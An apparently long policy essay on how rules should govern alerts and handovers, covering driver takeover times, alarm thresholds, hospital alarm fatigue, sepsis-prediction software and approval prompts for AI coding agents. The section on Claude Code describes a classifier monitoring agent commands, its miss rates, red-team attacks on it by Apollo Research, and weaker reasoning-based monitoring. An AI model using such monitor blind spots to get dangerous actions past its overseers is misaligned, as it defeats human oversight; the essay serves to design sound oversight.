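The regulation does less to prevent drivers from responding too soon. During a takeover request, the car can hand over control once the driver holds the wheel and the car confirms that the driver is attentive. A driver counts as attentive if they are looking at the road, looking at the rear-view mirrors or turning their head mainly towards the driving task. None of these shows that the driver understands the traffic. No technology can currently tell whether someone's mind is on driving, according to an article on Mercedes-Benz's Drive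 Pilot in the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, so monitoring has to rely on gaze, posture and hands.

### How long drivers take

Britain's Department for Transport (DfT) has questioned whether ten seconds is enough for a driver to take over. The Institute of Transport Administration's *DfT concern over 10-second rule for all-lane keeping systems* (2025) describes the study behind this concern, which the research firm Lacuna Agency ran with University College London and Loughborough University. The team tested 97 people in simulators at the two universities. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway while participants did things such as reading a magazine, playing a phone game or eating popcorn. It then prompted them to take over because of roadworks or congestion.

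Nobody had told the participants about the ten-second rule. Many tried to take over quickly, but some needed longer than ten seconds because they put their things away carefully or were slow to respond. The DfT said this variability raised concerns about the ten-second period.

The study's findings on phones may be more worrying. Phone users took control faster than other participants, but they often kept using the phone while driving manually, and they may not have understood what they needed to do. Participants in general rarely checked their mirrors after the request. Regulation 157 requires the car to switch off its own screens, but the car can't switch off a phone. A longer time limit would help people who put their things away carefully, but not someone who takes the wheel after three seconds with a game still running on their phone.

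Other experiments also found that response times vary widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and their responses were slower and more variable when they had been reading a magazine than when they had been watching the system. These times were much longer than those in earlier research, which had mostly tested urgent situations.

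*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues, 2019) is the largest comparison of takeover times, covering 129 studies. On average, drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when a sound or vibration accompanied the request, and more slowly when they were holding a device or had to look at something other than the road. They also responded faster if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect, so a manufacturer can't account for slow drivers simply by testing older ones.

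Two of these results should make regulators cautious about response times measured in the laboratory. Participants who have just practised a takeover respond faster than owners who last saw a takeover request months ago. People also respond faster when a situation is urgent, so a measured time partly depends on how much time participants thought they had. The slowest drivers in a calm experiment might have moved faster in a real emergency, though perhaps not more safely. Most of this research also took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

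Drivers need time to regain steady control after they take the wheel. In a simulator study, Merat, Jamson, Lai and colleagues (2014, *Transition to manual*) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. If a driver must immediately steer through a narrow lane at roadworks, the time they take to reach the wheel is the wrong measure of how much warning they need.

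An illustration shows how a wide spread defeats a fixed limit. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, so that a few people take far longer than most. Let the median be 5 seconds and let σ, which measures the spread, be 0.6. The share of drivers who need longer than *t* seconds is then

1 − Φ( ln(*t* / 5) / 0.6 )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For ten seconds, ln(2) / 0.6 is about 1.16, and about 12% of drivers lie beyond it.

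| Time allowed | Drivers who need longer | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 50% | 181 m |
| 10 seconds | 12% | 361 m |
| 15 seconds | 3.4% | 542 m |
| 20 seconds | 1.0% | 722 m |
| 30 seconds | 0.1% | 1,083 m |

Drivers in this example take about six seconds on average, so a manufacturer could truthfully report that the average driver takes over with four seconds to spare, even though one driver in eight misses the limit. That share also depends heavily on the spread. With the same median, a σ of 0.4 would put about 4% of drivers over ten seconds, and a σ of 0.8 would put 19% over. A rule that asks manufacturers only for an average therefore leaves out the most important figure, the share of drivers who miss the limit.

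Extending the limit helps only up to a point. The limit would have to be 20 seconds to give 99% of these drivers enough time, so a car at 130 km/h would have to identify the problem more than 700 metres ahead. It can do that for a motorway exit on its map, but often not for a load that has just fallen off a truck. For hazards like that, the car needs a fallback that works without the driver.

### UN Regulation 185

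The newer UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving in general, including vehicles without a driver. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved it in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month. But according to the legal notice (United Nations, 2026), the draft went to member countries on 30 July and counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

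The two regulations take different approaches. In meeting records reproduced on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative explains that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests (*Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026).

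Some automated driving features rely on a person to take over and others do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, summarises how the sister global regulation treats the first kind. The system must verify that the person, called the fallback user, is ready before it hands over control. If no fallback user is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", which usually means a stop. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the vehicle engineering body SAE, states that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe place that traffic rules allow once the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, even if a driver is present.

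Checking that someone is ready raises the same difficulty as in Regulation 157. One criterion in the new text is that the person's gaze must fall on "the driving task relevant area". A proposal for the official guidance, on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), divides that area into zones such as the windscreen, the mirrors and the instrument display, and in some situations a look at one zone would be enough. A driver who glanced at the speedometer and took the wheel might pass the check.

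In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed changes to the June text (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). One would require the vehicle to carry out its fallback instead of starting a handover when the person has too little time to take over. This is the check described at the start of this section, and their proposal suggests that the June text does not state it clearly. Another change would end the handover and start the fallback if time runs out before the person is properly engaged.

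Other proposed changes deal with people who take over too early. The person would first have to show an appropriate response, and the vehicle would then hand over control gradually and could take it back if the person was not driving safely. Letting the vehicle take back control would protect the phone users in the British study more than a longer time limit would, because it depends on how they actually drive. But the car might also resist a driver who makes a sudden but correct swerve.

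Under another proposal, the handover would formally start with the request to take over, not with an earlier "get ready" message. This makes sense, because a manufacturer could otherwise use up the driver's time to respond on a message that asks for no action. Drivers would still benefit from the early notice.

The guidance may also affect how much evidence manufacturers collect. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed removing references to user numbers and statistical methods from the explanation of how much fallback-response testing is enough. Another Commission proposal still encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants and to test people other than engineers. A small sample can easily miss the long tail in the example above. If one driver in a hundred needs more than 20 seconds, a test with 30 drivers has about a 74% chance of including no such driver. The guidance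 is still a draft, and the forum will consider it for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### When no answer comes

The same working group has begun to discuss vehicles with remote human support. A British paper from October 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests that new requirements may be necessary for what a vehicle does when expected remote support does not come. The vehicle cannot tell whether the remote supervisor is busy with another vehicle or the connection is down, so it needs a fallback that starts after a fixed time in either case.

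People usually have more time to respond to AI agents. An agent that handles a company's accounts might stop and ask for approval before it pays an invoice. Harm seldom follows within seconds, and the person may answer in a minute or after the weekend. If the request arrives at 6 pm on Friday and the person returns at 9 am on Monday, it waits 63 hours. A median response time is of little use here, since the wait depends mostly on whether anyone is at work. The rule has to specify what the agent does until the person answers.

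If nobody responds to an alert, the system should usually do nothing. Some systems could instead be set to go ahead unless somebody objects within, say, ten minutes. An unread message then counts as consent, and a person who was in a meeting appears in the records as having approved a payment. A rule should forbid this setting for any action that people cannot easily undo. The US directive on autonomous weapons has a similar requirement that a weapon that has reached its limits break off or get further input from the operator.

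Waiting for a reply is not always safe. An agent that is moving customer records between two databases may stop halfway to ask a question and leave both incomplete. One that asks on Friday for permission to renew a website's security certificate may still be waiting when the certificate expires on Sunday. The deployer should therefore work out how long each kind of request can wait before the delay starts to cause harm. If a reply might not come in time, the agent should ask before it starts the job, or a second person should receive the request. The deployer can also authorise a limited fallback in advance, such as restoring the original database.

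A clause on this could be short:

> For each approval request, the deployer must record how long the request stays open, who receives it if the first person does not answer, and what the system does if time runs out. The system must not treat silence as approval.

The agent should check that the facts behind a request still hold before it acts on a late approval, and ask again if they have changed. Otherwise, if a colleague pays the invoice by hand on Saturday and the manager approves Friday's request on Monday without knowing this, the company pays twice. Short expiry times would also prevent the double payment, but if requests keep expiring and jobs keep failing overnight, staff will be tempted to approve everything in bulk before they go home.

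## Setting what triggers an alert

Once a company has shown that operators have time to respond, it has to choose the reading that triggers the alert. In the storage tank, splashing makes the level gauge fluctuate, so it sometimes reads high when the tank is safe and normal when the tank is close to overflowing. An alarm set at a low reading will catch nearly every real overfilling, but splashes will set it off too. Setting it at a high reading prevents these false alarms, but the alarm will then sound too late to stop some real overfillings.

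Signal detection theory describes this trade-off by separating the quality of a detector from the threshold that somebody chooses for it. The measure of quality is d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alert rate)

The detection rate is the share of dangerous conditions that set off the alert, and the false alert rate is the share of safe conditions that do. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes about 2.33. A detector that sets off the alert for the same share of dangerous and safe conditions has a d′ of zero. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ the same. To raise d′, a company needs a better sensor or more information.

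*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports an experiment in which participants looked for mines with the help of an automated aid. Half the trials contained a mine. The researchers held the aid's sensitivity (d′) at 2 and changed only its threshold. With the high threshold, the aid gave 6 false alerts in 50 safe trials and missed 11 of 50 mines. With the low threshold, it gave 12 false alerts and missed 5 mines. Both thresholds produced 17 errors in 100 trials, so the better one depends on how much worse it is to miss a mine than to search for one that isn't there.

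The same trade-off applies to timing. Jones (2007) points out in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a thesis on collision warnings, that an earlier warning gives the driver more time but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor may be wrong or the hazard may go away. Liquid enters the tank at one cubic metre a minute, so an alarm that sounds with room for 30 cubic metres left, instead of 20, gives the operator ten more minutes to respond. But it will also cause nuisance alerts during routine fillings that the operator was about to stop anyway.

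### How many alerts are true

Operators see the alerts but not the thousands of safe checks that produced none. What they experience is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be true. It depends on how common the danger is as well as on the detector:

positive predictive value = (p × D) / (p × D + (1 − p) × F)

Here p is the share of checks in which the dangerous condition is present, D is the detection rate and F is the false alert rate.

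Suppose a system makes 100,000 checks and a dangerous condition is present in 1 of every 1,000. The detector catches 99% of dangerous conditions and gives a false alert in 1% of safe checks. The 100 dangerous checks produce 99 true alerts, but the 99,900 safe checks produce 999 false ones, so only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, are true. If the false alert rate is cut to 0.1% and the detector still catches 99% of dangerous conditions, the false alerts fall to about 100 and the share of true alerts rises to about 50%.

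The company can't get that second result by moving the threshold. This detector has a d′ of about 4.65, so with a threshold strict enough to give 0.1% false alerts, it would catch only 94% of dangerous conditions. To keep detection at 99% at that false alert rate, the company needs a better sensor, or a second sensor that fails for different reasons.

Another option is to check only when danger is more likely. If the condition is present in 1 of every 100 checks made while the tank is filling, switching on the original detector only during filling would make 50% of its alerts true. But the operator would get no warning if liquid entered the tank when nobody meant to fill it.

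The formula also means that alerts become less trustworthy as a plant becomes safer. If better maintenance made the condition ten times rarer, only about 1% of alerts would be true, even with the same detector.

Drafters have to be careful with the phrase "false alarm rate", because people use it for both the share of safe cases that set off an alert and the share of alerts that are false. In the worked example, these figures are 1% and 91%, so the system would meet a clause requiring "a false alarm rate below 5%" under the first definition but not the second. Most hospital studies report the share of alerts that are false, while engineers who test detectors usually report the share of safe cases that set one off.

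### How people respond to unreliable alerts

People who receive mostly false alerts tend to stop answering them, which researchers call the cry wolf effect. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured this effect in students who worked on other tasks while alarms sounded. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered all or none.

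Matching, or answering alarms only as often as they tend to be true, is a poor strategy when answering takes little time or effort. If three alarms in four are true, an operator who matches ignores about a quarter of the real problems that set off an alarm, and would catch them all by answering every alarm.

Matching also changes which threshold is best. The table shows the detector from the worked example with only its threshold changed, assuming that the share of alerts operators answer equals the share that are true.

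| False alert rate | Dangers the detector misses, per 100 | Share of alerts that are true | Dangers that operators answer, per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 9% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 6 | 49% | 46 |
| 0.01% | 18 | 89% | 74 |
| 0.001% | 35 | 98% | 64 |

At the lowest threshold the detector misses almost nothing, but operators act on only 9 dangers in 100. At a much stricter threshold the detector misses 18, but operators act on 74. If the threshold is stricter still, operators act on fewer dangers, because the extra misses outweigh the extra trust. Real operators won't follow this assumption exactly. Bliss and his colleagues tested no alarm that was true less than a quarter of the time, and operators who can verify an alert by glancing at a second gauge may check every one. Even so, a company that counts only the detector's misses will probably set its threshold too low.

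Operators also have to decide how much to trust silence. Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on with other work when none does. In principle, compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are true, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. In the worked example, 9% of alerts are true but more than 99.99% of silences are correct, so an operator has much more reason to trust silence than an alert.

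Compliance and reliance are harder to separate in practice. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that misses reduced only reliance, whereas false alerts reduced both. A plausible reason is that operators who stop believing an alert go back to watching the instruments, so the alert no longer saves them any work.

Simulated drone flights gave results consistent with Meyer's distinction. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues divided participants into four groups and measured where they looked. One group had no automated monitor of the aircraft's systems and another had a perfect one. The other two had monitors that were right 60% of the time, one with a low threshold that produced false alerts and one with a high threshold that produced misses. All participants also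 had to complete a demanding mission and watch the ground.

Not every experiment finds a cry wolf effect. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watching road scenes ignored the warning sounds regardless of their reliability. The same paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a hazard. This benefit is limited to drivers who are already watching the road, since a driver reading a magazine has only the alert to rely on.

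### Alarms in hospitals

Hospitals have the best data on this outside the laboratory. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 made a sound. Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 alarms that had signalled dangerous heart rhythms, using written criteria and the patients' other recordings, such as blood pressure, and judged 88.8% of them false. About 11% were true, close to the 9% in the worked example.

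Many of the remaining alarms were nuisances. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Drew and colleagues traced many false alarms to the detection software. They recommend that it use all seven electrical recordings, because it failed to count some heartbeats that were faint in one recording but clear in another. This would raise d′, whereas a higher threshold would reduce false alarms only by missing more real events.

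Results differ between wards and devices. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a review of devices used outside intensive care, found false alert rates above 40% in seven of the 12 studies that reported one. For intensive care, *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* puts the share of actionable alarms at less than 23%. It uses a definition from the international standard for medical alarms, under which an alarm is actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. That definition would work well in a rule because it ties the alert to a response and a time limit.

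Nurses respond more slowly as useless alarms build up. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the general ward needed no action. When a potentially critical alarm went off and no clinician was in the room, nurses took longer to look in on the patient if there had been more useless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

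| Useless alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

On the ward, the slowest responses became much slower, while the typical response did not slow steadily. Looking only at the median would have missed the problem, just as looking only at an average misses the drivers who take 25 seconds to take over a car. The study cannot prove that the alarms caused the delay, because a patient whose monitor alarms 80 times in two hours may also keep a nurse busier, and the sample was too small to allow for that. A later study filmed 38 nurses for 551 hours. *These factors impact nurse response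 time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that only 50 of that study's 11,745 alarms, or about one in 235, were actionable.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson et al., 2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms in 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. Confirmation of the most severe alarms slowed by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour, while confirmation of the others slowed by one second for about every five. The monitors used a different sound for each level of severity, which may have helped staff keep responding quickly to the most severe alarms. However, the data did not show which alarms were true, and they measured how quickly staff pressed a button on the monitor,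 not how quickly they treated the patient.

### Alerts from clinical AI

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is hard to recognise early, so many hospitals use software to predict it. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scored every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had tested it properly.

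The best-known early test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an alert had a 12% chance of being true, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. No threshold could have fixed this, because the model was weak. Its area under the curve, which measures accuracy across all thresholds, was 0.63, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

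Much of that gap came from Epic's definition of sepsis, which dated the condition from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned partly to predict what doctors already suspected. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. Even a correct alert is a nuisance if doctors are already treating the patient.

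Epic replaced the model in 2022, although more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. Examining four to eight patients to find one case may well be worthwhile for a disease that kills so many.

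The study also shows that a regulator should not write a fixed score into a rule, because a score that catches enough cases in one hospital can miss too many in another. To catch 60% of cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37, even though each had adjusted the model to its own patients.

The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the model gives no reliable score then if the patient has had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of the cases there.

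How researchers count alerts can matter more than which model they test. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran a new sepsis model in 31,951 hospital stays around Boston without showing staff its alerts. When they counted each stay once, using its highest score, 14.5% of alerts were true, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they counted each prediction separately, as true if sepsis followed within eight hours, about 4% were true, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The second figure is closer to what nurses and doctors experience, because they receive alerts one at a time, but a company that may choose its own method will naturally publish the first.

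Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this because muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts in their data, though the share of true ones stayed low. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting cut the model's area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. This was probably because early false alerts silenced later ones that came closer to the onset of sepsis. They tested the version that Epic ships, without local adjustment, in a single hospital system, so the drop may be smaller elsewhere. Still, a hospital that mutes alerts should count the silenced ones as missed.

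### Approval prompts from AI agents

Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. These requests worked as alerts to possible harm with the lowest possible threshold, so they flagged nearly every command, safe or dangerous. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 0.1% of the requests flag a dangerous command.

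Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. More worryingly, the August article also reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off, and that nearly half of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands through automatically. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

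Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's answer is "auto mode", in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews each risky command and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and let through only six that they had stopped. Requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since fewer interruptions make its product more useful. The testers were also not working on their own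 code, and people with more to lose might read more carefully, but this seems very unlikely to close the gap of 75 percentage points between the testers and the classifier.

People push back when they get a question worth thinking about. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code asked them to approve, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Approving one plan is probably a better use of a person's attention than approving its fifty steps one by one, provided something else checks the steps.

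Anthropic's earlier article shows the threshold trade-off in a working system. The first stage of its classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons for longer but reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can remove alerts but not add them.

| | Harmless commands blocked | Dangerous commands missed | Share of blocks that are correct, if 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous |
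| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the formula, not reported by Anthropic. The second stage makes a block far more believable but lets through more than twice as many dangerous commands. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" had not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

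In Claude Code's auto mode, when the classifier blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

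This replaces a compliance problem with a reliance problem. Users no longer have to answer hundreds of prompts, but they have to trust that a command is safe when no prompt appears, and they have little reason to look at the commands the classifier lets through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Alerts that depend on reading a model's visible reasoning are also becoming less effective, because models increasingly solve hard problems without showing that reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

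In Anthropic's test, requiring a person to approve every action of an AI agent was the weaker safeguard. A better rule would require approval only for actions that people cannot easily undo, and would require the provider to measure how often reviewers catch dangerous actions.

### Which limit a rule should set

A regulator could require a minimum share of true alerts, set a maximum miss rate, or oblige the company to justify its threshold.

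| Limit | How an inspector can check it | How a company can meet it badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum share of true alerts | Read the alert log, if staff record whether each alert was true | Raise the threshold until only obvious dangers set off the alert |
| Maximum miss rate | Run tests with conditions known to be dangerous | Alert on almost everything |
| Duty to justify the threshold | Read the analysis and question its assumptions | Write a justification for whatever threshold is already in place |

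A rule that sets only a minimum share of true alerts, which is the same as a maximum share of false ones, addresses what operators complain about but encourages companies to let more dangers go undetected. Suppose the rule requires 95% of alerts to be true. The company in the worked example could comply without improving its detector, by moving to the strictest threshold in the table. Then 98% of its alerts would be true, but the detector would miss 35 dangers in 100 instead of one. The log would not show this, because a missed alert leaves no entry. A company that disabled the alert altogether would have no false alerts. The US rule on aircraft alerts avoids this problem by requiring designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts, without capping their number.

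A single minimum for the share of alerts that must be correct also works badly for rare dangers. If a condition occurs once in a million checks, and a detector catches 99% of cases and gives false alerts in 0.1% of safe ones, only about one in 1,000 of its alerts will be correct. A fire alarm with that record would still be worth keeping. For such conditions, the operator needs a quick way to verify the alert, or the system needs a fallback that does not depend on the operator believing it.

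A maximum miss rate limits the failures that kill people, but it is harder to check. Dangerous conditions are rare in service, so the evidence has to come from tests, and the result depends heavily on the test cases. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real dangerous actions from its employees' sessions and 11% of the commands in the study with paid testers. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with artificial cases, it missed 12% before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. All of these figures are accurate, but a provider allowed to choose would publish the lowest. The regulator or an independent tester should therefore choose the cases and keep some of them secret, as Apollo did.

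The two limits work better together, because a company then can't comply just by setting the threshold to an extreme. A specification for forward collision warnings by CAMP (1999), a crash avoidance partnership of car manufacturers, already had separate requirements for the zone in which a warning should sound and for nuisance alerts. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the detector is not good enough, and the company has to improve it or stop counting the alert as a safeguard. Epic's first model would have failed any reasonable pair of limits, since it missed two-thirds of cases and most of its alerts were false.

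A duty to justify the threshold suits the many alerts for which a regulator has no good basis for a number. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, observe that designers currently have no guidance on the best threshold beyond an assumption that false alerts and misses cost the same. That assumption is rarely reasonable. If a missed alert costs C_m and a false one costs C_f, the standard calculation is to alert whenever the probability of danger exceeds

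C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alert, the system should alert when the chance of danger is as low as 1 in 1,001. But this calculation assumes that one alert doesn't affect the response to the next. A nurse who has heard 80 useless alarms in two hours may take longer to answer the next one, so each false alert also makes later true ones less effective. A threshold justified without counting this effect will be too low, and an inspector should ask for the response rates used to justify it.

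For the few alerts that protect against rapid, fatal harm, the rule could set both limits in numbers. For the rest, a clause could require figures that are hard to pick selectively:

For each alert, the provider must state the condition it detects, the share of dangerous conditions it misses and the share of individual alerts that are true. The provider must measure both shares on cases it did not use to set the threshold. It must also give the same figures for one higher and one lower threshold and explain its choice of threshold. A deployer that changes the threshold, or mutes the alert for any period, must measure both shares again.

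The figures for neighbouring thresholds let an inspector see what the company gave up by choosing its threshold. If a slightly lower one would have halved the misses for two extra alerts a week, the company will find its choice hard to defend. The last sentence of the clause covers cases like the hospitals using Epic's model, where the provider supplies the score and each customer sets the score that triggers an alert. A regular review of false alarms can show the deployer when its own figures have drifted from the provider's.

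## Specifying how alerts are presented

An accurate, timely alert can still fail if the operator doesn't notice it or can't tell what it means. Those two problems account for 17 of the 54 failures that Mumaw counted in aviation accidents. The most developed rule for preventing them is 14 CFR 25.1322, the US airworthiness standard for flight deck alerts on large aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) agreed to the same wording.

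### The aircraft rule, clause by clause

The current text, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, took effect in January 2011. Paragraph (a) requires every alert to give the crew the information they need to identify the condition and decide what to do about it, if anything. The crew must be able to detect and understand the alert easily in all foreseeable conditions, including when other alerts are present. The system must remove the alert when the condition ends.

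When the FAA consulted on this wording, Boeing and the Air Line Pilots Association wanted the rule to say that an alert should "help" the crew determine the right action. The FAA refused because this would weaken the duty to provide enough information for an informed decision. A manufacturer could then have argued that a single amber light complied, since it helps a little. Airbus wanted exceptions to the duty to remove outdated alerts, for instance when the aircraft has lost the data showing whether the condition persists. The FAA refused this too, because an outdated alert clutters the display and distracts the crew from other alerts. If the aircraft can't tell whether the condition has ended, the alert stays on and pilots should usually assume that the condition persists.

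Paragraph (b) sorts alerts into levels, and paragraph (e) gives each level its colour:

| Level | When the crew must notice | When the crew must respond | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | No fixed urgency | Later, if at all | Any except red or green |

An alert's level depends on how soon the crew must act, not on how bad the outcome could be. This makes the classification fairly easy to check, because an inspector can ask whether each warning requires the crew to act immediately. If it doesn't, the alert belongs at a lower level.

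Under paragraph (c), warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two of sight, hearing and touch. A pilot looking out of the window may miss a light, and one talking to a controller may miss a tone. Cessna argued that some cautions need only one signal, but the FAA kept the requirement because cautions, like warnings, need immediate awareness. Manufacturers must also rank alerts within each level where necessary, and let the crew acknowledge an alert and stop its flashing or noise, unless another requirement makes it continuous. The message should remain available until the condition ends, even after the crew silences the noise.

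Paragraph (d) deals with false and nuisance alerts, which make crews slower to believe later alerts. Makers must design the system to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. They must also provide a way to silence an alert that is caused by a fault in the alerting system and interferes with flying the aircraft. The crew must not be able to operate this control by accident or out of habit, and the flight deck must clearly show when it has been used. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association complained that a duty to "minimize" the effects of false alerts would set a standard that kept changing. The FAA agreed, since it expects makers to use better methods as they become available.

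Paragraph (f) limits the use of red, amber and yellow for anything other than alerts. Weather radar may use them because pilots need to see dangerous weather quickly, but a maker could not normally use them for branding. Airbus asked permission to show some red failure flags that need no immediate response. The FAA replied that pilots would then have to work out which kind of red flag they were looking at, and would respond more slowly to all of them. On displays with only one colour, such as many head-up displays, makers must distinguish alert levels by other means, such as shape or position.

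The FAA had also proposed to ban amber and yellow for advisories, but Boeing and Airbus replied that they knew of no accident or incident in which a crew had confused a caution with an advisory. Flight decks also have few distinguishable colours to spare. The final rule allows amber advisories and takes precedence over the FAA's guidance, where one list in an appendix still excludes them.

### The advisory circular

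That guidance is Advisory Circular 25.1322-1, a non-binding document the FAA published in December 2010. It describes one acceptable way to comply, and a maker may propose another. The word "must" in the circular applies only to makers who have chosen this method, and they should document and explain any departures from it. The FAA isn't bound by the circular either, and can ask for more evidence or a design change if it becomes convinced that following the guidance would not satisfy the rule.

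Under the circular, only one sound should play at a time when several alerts are active. A more urgent sound should interrupt a less urgent one if waiting would delay the crew's response, and the interrupted alert can repeat afterwards if its condition persists. On the screen, the crew must be able to tell which alert is the newest or most urgent, for example by its position at the top of its group. If the messages don't all fit, the display should show how many more there are and how urgent they are.

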